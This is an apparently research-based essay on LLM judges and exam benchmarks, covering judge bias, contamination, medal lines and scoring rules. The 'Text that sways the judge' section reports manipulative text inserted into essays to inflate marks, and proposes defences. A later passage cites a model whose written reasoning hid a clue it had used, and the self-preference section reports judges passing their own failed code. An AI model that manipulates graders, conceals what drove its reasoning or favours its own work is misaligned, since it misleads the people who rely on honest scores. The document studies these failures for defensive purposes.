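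*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compared LLM judges with human annotators on analyses of European Court of Human Rights cases. On comprehensiveness, three LLM judges agreed with each other much more than three human annotators did (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 against 0.09), but each LLM judge's correlation with the average human score was only 0.16 to 0.33. The study concludes that the LLM judges followed a shared pattern of their own.

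That may be so, but the human scores were too noisy to establish it. If 0.09 is the reliability of one annotator, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.23, and even a noise-free judge would correlate with that average at only about 0.48. It is safer to conclude that the judges' agreement with each other doesn't show whether they were right. In the Durham physics experiment, a false official solution misled all five judges, and using a panel doesn't protect against an error like that.

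### Longer answers

All six of Lin's judges tended to give higher marks to longer answers to the same question, with median rank correlations between length and mark of 0.60 to 0.74. This looks like a bias towards length, although Claude Sonnet 5's answers got almost the same average mark as GPT-5.6 Luna's (0.875 against 0.868) despite being 2.3 times as long (about 520 characters against 230). At high reasoning effort, Luna's shorter answers scored 0.055 higher.

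A hypothetical question with four one-mark criteria shows how both results can be true. Two models each answer it three times, and the wordier model uses 2.3 times as many characters to make the same points.

| Criteria met | Mark | Concise model's length | Wordy model's length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 100 | 230 |
| 3 | 3 | 200 | 460 |
| 4 | 4 | 400 | 920 |

Across the six answers, length and mark have a rank correlation of 0.72, because covering more criteria takes more words. But both models average three marks, so the wordier model gains nothing from its style. Lin describes this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship at one level disappears or reverses at another.

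This explanation is plausible, but a comparison of two models can't rule out a bias towards length. If Sonnet's answers were slightly weaker in content, a small reward for length could have made up the difference. A direct test is to pad an answer with text that adds nothing and check that its mark doesn't rise, as Nagl recommends. The test matters most for essays, where OPRAISE's judges did slightly favour longer work.

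### Answers by the judge's own model

A judge may also favour answers by its own model, or by others from the same developer. Lin's Luna judges gave Luna's answers an average of 0.874 and Sonnet's 0.886. The Sonnet judges gave them 0.861 and 0.864 respectively. Sonnet's lead was smaller with Sonnet judging (0.003) than with Luna judging (0.012), which is the opposite of what self-preference would produce.

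With only one model per family, an evaluator can't tell from this result whether judges are responding to a family or to one particular model. Luna's judges might favour their own family in general but also give high marks to Sonnet's way of answering, so that the two effects cancel out. Separating them requires several models from each family.

Even two models per family may not be enough to separate a judge's preference for its own answers from a preference for its family's. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges ranked medical answers using five criteria and placed their own family's two answers 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. One of those two answers was often by the judge's own model, so the study couldn't show whether judges also favoured the other model in their family.

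*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found self-preference even on criteria that a program can check. On coding problems, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when the code was its own as when it came from an unrelated model. It was right on 97% of all tests, so these errors were uncommon. On simple instructions, such as avoiding commas, 11 of 12 judges favoured their own answers, but the effect was statistically significant for only two. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points.

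Some of the coding result may arise because a model that makes a mistake when writing code may make the same mistake when reading it. An official answer makes this less likely, which may be why Lin found no self-preference. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of judges from several model families reduced the bias but didn't remove it. It is simpler to use a judge from a family that isn't being tested, if a good enough one is available.

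### Reworded answers and uncertain marks

Deng, Farber and colleagues (*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, 2026) tested how easily small changes to an answer affect its mark. They had Qwen 2.5 72B grade students' short science answers using a reference answer and a rubric. The model matched the human label for 76% of answers when choosing between correct and incorrect, but for only 57% when choosing among five labels. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, fell from 0.51 to 0.34. The model often labelled partly correct answers as correct and irrelevant ones as partly correct.

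Paraphrasing the answers made little difference to accuracy, while typing errors and extra words reduced it. Replacing words with synonyms reduced it most, but a program chose the synonyms, and some changed the meaning or broke the grammar. In those cases the judge may have been right to lower the mark. A fair test needs someone to confirm that the reworded answer still deserves the same credit.

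Deng and colleagues also had the judge mark each answer ten times and refer it to a person when the marks differed too much. The table shows the effect of raising the required agreement from 55% to 95%.

| Labels | Answers the judge kept | Accuracy on those answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two | 98.2% → 85.6% | 77.4% → 81.1% |
| Five | 92.8% → 54.0% | 59.3% → 64.1% |

The stricter rule did pick out harder answers. With either set of labels, the judge had been right on only about 52% of the extra answers deferred. But with five labels, people would have to mark nearly half the answers, and the judge would still be wrong on 36% of the rest. Deferral based on disagreement between runs misses any mistake the judge makes in every run. Nagl adds that even a method with a guaranteed level of accuracy guarantees it only on average, for scripts like those used to calibrate it.

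### Text that sways the judge

Text in an answer can influence a judge's mark without improving the answer, even if the judge has a rubric. Karjus and colleagues added such text to Estonian school essays. With a simple, unprotected prompt, the marks rose by an average of 6.43 out of 27, and by at least 2 for every essay. Nagl cites tests on several rubric-based graders in which such attempts succeeded 56.9% of the time on average.

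Deng and colleagues' judge rejected more than 90% of manipulative inputs, but those inputs replaced the student's answer entirely. A judge can reject text with no science in it more easily than it can ignore manipulative text added to a mediocre answer.

Even without deliberate manipulation, a tested model's score can rise for reasons specific to one judge. Nagl describes earlier work in which researchers tuned prompts to get higher marks for legal answers. Prompts tuned on a lenient judge worked better with other judges than prompts tuned on a strict judge, which fitted the strict judge's preferences too closely. If developers have used the same judge to improve a model, the model's mark may partly reflect that judge's preferences.

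*The ethics of deploying Large Language Models in high-stakes automarking* (Morley and Walland, 2025) discusses the risks for the exam board Cambridge University Press & Assessment. It recommends several layers of protection against manipulation: attacking the system before students can, instructing the judge to resist it, screening answers with a separate model, and having examiners look out for odd wording. No screen is perfect, and a stricter one will also flag more honest answers.

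A judge may also respond to language associated with a social group. In one study, language models made negative associations with African American English even when nobody mentioned the writer's race. The study didn't involve marking, so this is a risk to test for rather than a measured error in marks.

A judge's written reasons may not reveal everything that influenced its grade. Morley and Walland cite an Anthropic test in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a clue to answer questions, but on one set of questions its written reasoning mentioned the clue only 30% of the time. They consider examiners' explanations more trustworthy because examiners are trained and held accountable. Their case is strongest for English examinations, where several studies found no sign that a candidate's sex affected the marking. But according to Nagl, grades in German state law examinations differ by gender and by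 the origin of the candidate's name.

### Checks before and during marking

An evaluator can start with the blank and official-answer sheets that Lin used. Nagl suggests adding an off-topic answer and a copy of the question's own text, which should both score close to zero. A judge that gives marks for copied text is probably giving them for the right vocabulary.

The judge can mark a sample of real answers at least three times. Using the median of three marks removes isolated failures, such as the three zeros that Lin's judges gave to official answers, but it won't correct a judge that is consistently too harsh.

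A second judge, preferably from another developer, can mark the same sample. Examiners should then mark the answers on which the two judges differ most, along with some on which they agree, since both can make the same mistake. If the examiners' marks show that a judge is too harsh or too lenient, the evaluator can adjust its marks. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, adjusting each judge's average to match the human marks on 100 essays reduced the typical error from 191 points to 160 out of 1,000. Most of the error remained because the judges also ranked the essays differently from the human markers.

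The evaluator should also fix the exact version of the judge and record it with the scores. All five version changes in that study altered how harshly the judge marked. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5 did, so an evaluator who switched between them partway through could mistake the change for a decline in the tested models. Re-marking a fixed set of 20 essays would usually have revealed four of the five changes, but detecting the smallest, a shift of 19 points, would have taken about 100 essays. A provider can also withdraw the chosen version, as happened with Sonnet 4 during the study. Evaluators can avoid this risk by keeping their own copy of an open-weight judge.

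## What an examination score says about a model

Evaluators often base larger claims on a mark, such as that a model passed an examination or reached gold-medal level. These claims depend on thresholds set for human candidates. A pass mark is usually fixed, while a medal depends on how the other candidates did. At the International Olympiad in Informatics, according to *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026), roughly the top twelfth of contestants get gold, the next sixth silver and the next quarter bronze.

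Medal lines therefore move from year to year. At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the gold line was 35 out of 42 in 2025 and 29 in 2026. The system in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) officially entered the 2026 contest and scored 30, enough for gold that year but only for silver the year before. The official graders gave it full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two. Without those two points it would have missed gold. Two model-based evaluations had given the one-point proofs higher scores than the official graders did.

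A fixed mark can be just as hard to interpret. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) compares models with the candidates in Vietnam's national graduation examination. In economics and law, a mark of 6 out of 10 was higher than the marks of 8% of candidates in 2025 and 74% in 2026.

### Where HiPhO draws the gold line

The International Physics Olympiad (IPhO) awards medals on the combined score from a theory exam worth 30 marks and an experimental exam worth 20. Models take only the theory exam, so their scores can't be compared directly with the official gold line. Yu and colleagues instead use the lowest theory score of any gold medallist, which was 19.7 in 2025. The silver and bronze lines, set the same way, were 12.1 and 7.2. Models are at a slight disadvantage because they can score at most 29.4 without the drawing items.

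Choosing the lowest score has a larger effect, which favours the models. If the official gold line were 35 out of 50, a student with 19 marks for theory and 18 for the experiment would win gold, and one with 24 and 10 would not. HiPhO's method would set the theory line at 19 or lower, so the second student's 24 in theory would count as gold.

A model that reaches 19.7 has therefore done at least as well in theory as one student who won gold, but that doesn't show it would have won gold. A model's rank among the medallists is more informative. The best model in HiPhO's original results, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 22.7 over eight runs, and 21 of the 37 gold medallists had higher theory scores.

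*ScienceArena* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 13 science olympiad papers, set the gold line for the same exam at 23.4. Only 21 of the 37 gold medallists scored above 22.7, so at least 16 would have fallen short of 23.4. Of the 14 models in ScienceArena's main evaluation, six reached 23.4 and 11 reached HiPhO's gold line of 19.7.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's 12 golds on HiPhO's 13 papers also reflect different standards. For the four papers from the Pearl River Delta, Yu and colleagues had scores only for Hong Kong's contestants, so they set the medal lines at the lowest scores of Hong Kong's medallists. The two F=MA papers have no medals, so "gold" means the score needed to qualify for the next US round. Gemini missed gold only on the 2025 European olympiad, where it scored 14.9 and the gold line was 16.5.

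Human scores can include adjustments too. Physics Today's *France hosts 55th International Physics Olympiad* reports that in 2025 a US contestant found an error in the first theory question and left the question unanswered. The organisers gave him full credit. Physics Today's *High schoolers compete in European and International Physics Olympiads* reports that in 2026 they revised the scoring because some students had faulty experimental kits. A model's score doesn't normally include such allowances, though a medal cutoff may depend on them.

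### Scores on the 2025 physics paper

The table shows the main results for Google's Gemini models on the IPhO 2025 theory paper. Huang cites Qiu and colleagues, who built an agent called Physics Supernova, for the scores of 21.4 and 23.5, and Google for the 26.3.

| System | Score | Marked by | Model released before the exam |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Qiu and colleagues) | 21.4 | People | Yes |
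| Gemini 2.5 Pro (HiPhO) | 22.7 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (ScienceArena) | 24.1 | Olympiad medallists | Yes |
| Physics Supernova, using Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.5 | People | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25.2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | No |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 26.3 | Gemini | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (ScienceArena) | 29.45 | Gemini judge | No |
| Huang's agent, using Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 30, five times | Huang | No |

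The scores rise steeply, but the first three rows, all for the same model, differ by as much as 2.7 points. The evaluators used different graders and prompts, and scores also vary by chance between runs.

*P1-VL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of progress because it kept HiPhO's judge and its rule of taking the larger of two scores. Under those conditions, Gemini's score rose from 22.7 for version 2.5 Pro to 25.2 for version 3 Pro, and its average over all 13 HiPhO papers rose from 37.7 to 42.7. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 both scored 22.3, but the average rose from 37.4 to 40.6, so a real improvement can easily fail to show in the score on a single paper.

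Some of the gains come from the software around a model. Human markers gave Physics Supernova 2.1 points more than Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. Huang's agent corrected the sign errors that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview made in individual attempts, so the agent's perfect scores measure the model and agent together.

A model's score also depends on how the evaluator presents the questions. In ScienceArena's comparison of prompting methods, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 24.19 when it answered a whole problem at once and 27.30 when it answered one part at a time. In the main evaluation, which also used one part at a time, Gemini scored 29.45. GPT-5.5 scored 25.63 in the comparison but 22.08 in the main evaluation. A difference of two or three points between separate evaluations is therefore weak evidence that one model is better.

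Huang's total is 6.5 points above Physics Supernova's. Correcting the paper's errors and forgiving minor omissions probably added to Huang's scores, but most of the criteria involved were worth only a few tenths of a point. A better model and a better agent probably explain more of the gap. The paper may also have been in the newer model's training data.

### Why a knowledge cutoff is not enough

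Contamination occurs when a model's training data include the test. Published examinations are especially prone to it, because the official solution and marking scheme are often available alongside the questions. A model trained on all three could learn both the answers and which steps earn marks.

Google gives January 2025 as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's knowledge cutoff. The IPhO theory exam took place on 21 July 2025, and Google released the model on 19 February 2026. Huang explains that a cutoff before the exam doesn't rule out contamination, because the cutoff usually refers to pre-training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. Developers may build several releases on the same pre-trained model, and they improve its reasoning by training it further on selected problems, which can be newer than the cutoff.

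Olympiad problems suit this further training because they are difficult and a program can check many of the answers. Luo and colleagues trained their own models on 8,033 physics problems, 4,126 of them from olympiads up to 2023. That excludes the 2025 paper, and students also practise on past papers. But it shows that developers train on olympiad problems, and another developer might include problems from after 2023.

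A release date before the exam is better protection. Google released the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 17 June 2025, more than a month before the IPhO paper. The 24.1 points the medallists gave it are therefore much safer evidence than a later model's 29.45. Even a release date isn't conclusive if a provider updates a model without changing its name.

Huang's solutions don't always include the two limits that the scheme rewards but the question doesn't ask for. This is weak evidence against memorisation, because a model that had memorised the scheme would probably have included them more consistently. The model could still have learned the answers or the general method.

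Newly set papers provide a cleaner test. GMA News reported that technology companies at the 2026 IMO received the problems only after the students had taken the exam, and had to submit answers within a time limit for the organisers to grade. Huawei's assistant Celia scored 28.6 out of 30 on the IPhO 2026 theory paper under the official marking standards, according to Qianlong's promotional article *华为小艺在国际物理奥赛 IPhO 2026高分超出理论金牌线，展现硬核物理推理实力* (2026).

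All 14 models in ScienceArena scored higher on the 2026 IPhO paper than on the 2025 one, although their listed release dates came before the 2026 exam. GPT-5.5 rose from 22.08 to 29.75. If memorisation were the main reason for high scores, the models should have done better on the older paper. But the 2026 paper may have been easier, and some models received the original images for it but only text descriptions for 2025. The images probably weren't the main reason for the increase, because in a separate test on 12 questions with figures, models averaged 72.75% with images and 71.73% with accurate descriptions.

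Human results can help separate contamination from difficulty. Nguyen and colleagues checked whether models lost ground on Vietnam's 2026 papers after allowing for the change in candidates' marks. They found no statistically significant sign of contamination, but with only ten subjects the test could have missed a moderate effect.

Once the organisers publish a new paper, later models may have trained on it. If an evaluator runs only the newest model on each year's paper, a higher score may just mean that the paper was easier. The evaluator can avoid this by also running older models on the new paper, provided they are still available.

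### When the rule for adding marks changes the ranking

Two evaluators who agree on which answers are right can still rank models differently if they add up the marks differently. Part II of Vietnam's examination is a simple example, although its items aren't long-form. Each question has four statements, which the candidate must judge true or false. The official scheme gives much more for the fourth correct decision than for the others.

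| Correct statements | Official mark | Proportional mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On the 2026 biology paper, the model Qwen3.5-27B got 3, 2, 3 and 3 statements right on the four questions. Nguyen and colleagues also answered every question with the same pattern of true and false, without reading the questions, and got 2, 4, 1 and 4 right. Both totals are 11 out of 16, worth 2.75 marks under proportional credit. Under the official scheme, Qwen gets 0.50 + 0.25 + 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.75, and the repeated pattern gets 0.25 + 1.00 + 0.10 + 1.00 = 2.35.

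Across all the papers, scoring Part II by the official rule instead of proportional credit kept Claude Opus 5 in first place but swapped third and fourth. Claude Sonnet 5 judged more statements correctly than Qwen3.5-27B (93.5% against 92.6%) but earned slightly less per question (0.881 against 0.884) because its errors were spread over more questions. On the 2025 history paper, the same change lowered Qwen3.5-27B from the 90th percentile of candidates to the 77th.

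Long-form schemes can make one mark depend on another, for example when an accuracy mark requires a method mark. An evaluator who only counts the share of criteria met may then rank models differently than the official marks would.

### Scores near the maximum

On the IPhO 2026 exam, six of ScienceArena's 14 models tied at 29.75 out of 30. The exam can't show which of the six is best, or whether a newer model has improved on them by much. GPT-5.5 got 29.75 every time the researchers repeated the exam. The missing quarter of a point may come from one criterion that the models consistently miss, or from the marking scheme or the judge. An evaluator would need to check that criterion before treating the loss as a weakness in physics.

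Models are also getting full or nearly full marks on other examinations. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 averaged 9.67 and 9.64 out of 10 on 18 complete Vietnamese papers, and each got full marks on eight of them. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that a model from the Chinese company Xiaohongshu got a perfect score at the 2026 IMO under official judging. Seven of the 666 human contestants also got full marks.

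ScienceArena found that models still had more room to improve in chemistry. The best model scored 48.95 out of 60 on the 2025 international theory paper, against 57.1 for the top student. The models earned 78.4% of the marks on physical chemistry but only 34.7% on stereochemistry, the study of how atoms are arranged in space. The topic scores are more useful than the total, since two models with the same total could have very different weaknesses.

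### Whether the exam measures the same ability

Examiners choose questions that separate stronger students from weaker ones, but these questions may not separate models, because different things are difficult for models. Nguyen and colleagues ranked the 18 Vietnamese examination papers by candidates' average marks and by each model's marks. For Qwen3.5-27B, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.04. Candidates had their lowest average, 4.78 out of 10, on the 2025 mathematics paper, where Qwen got 10. Qwen's lowest standing relative to the candidates was on a history paper where they averaged 6.52.

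Eighteen papers are a small sample, and high scores leave little room for variation. But the marks for Qwen and GPT-5.5 put the papers in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.86, so they varied enough to show agreement where it existed. How hard a paper is for students is evidently a poor guide to how hard it is for these models.

An examination score may predict less about a model's simple skills than about a student's. A student who can derive a difficult formula can usually read a value from a graph, so an examiner doesn't need to test every simple skill. On IPhO 2025, GPT-5 correctly worked out the theory for one question but then used the wrong point on the curve, and the medallists gave it 0.3 out of 0.5. In HiPhO, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 86% on text-only questions and 67% on questions with data in a figure. A high theory score is also no evidence that a model could carry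 out the experiment, which was worth 40% of the students' marks.

Exam conditions also differ, because every student has the same time and hands in one script, while an evaluator decides how much computation a model may use. In *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026), a compact model called SU-01 scored 21 on the 2025 IMO problems when it answered directly, enough for bronze. With more computation while answering, it scored 35, exactly the gold threshold.
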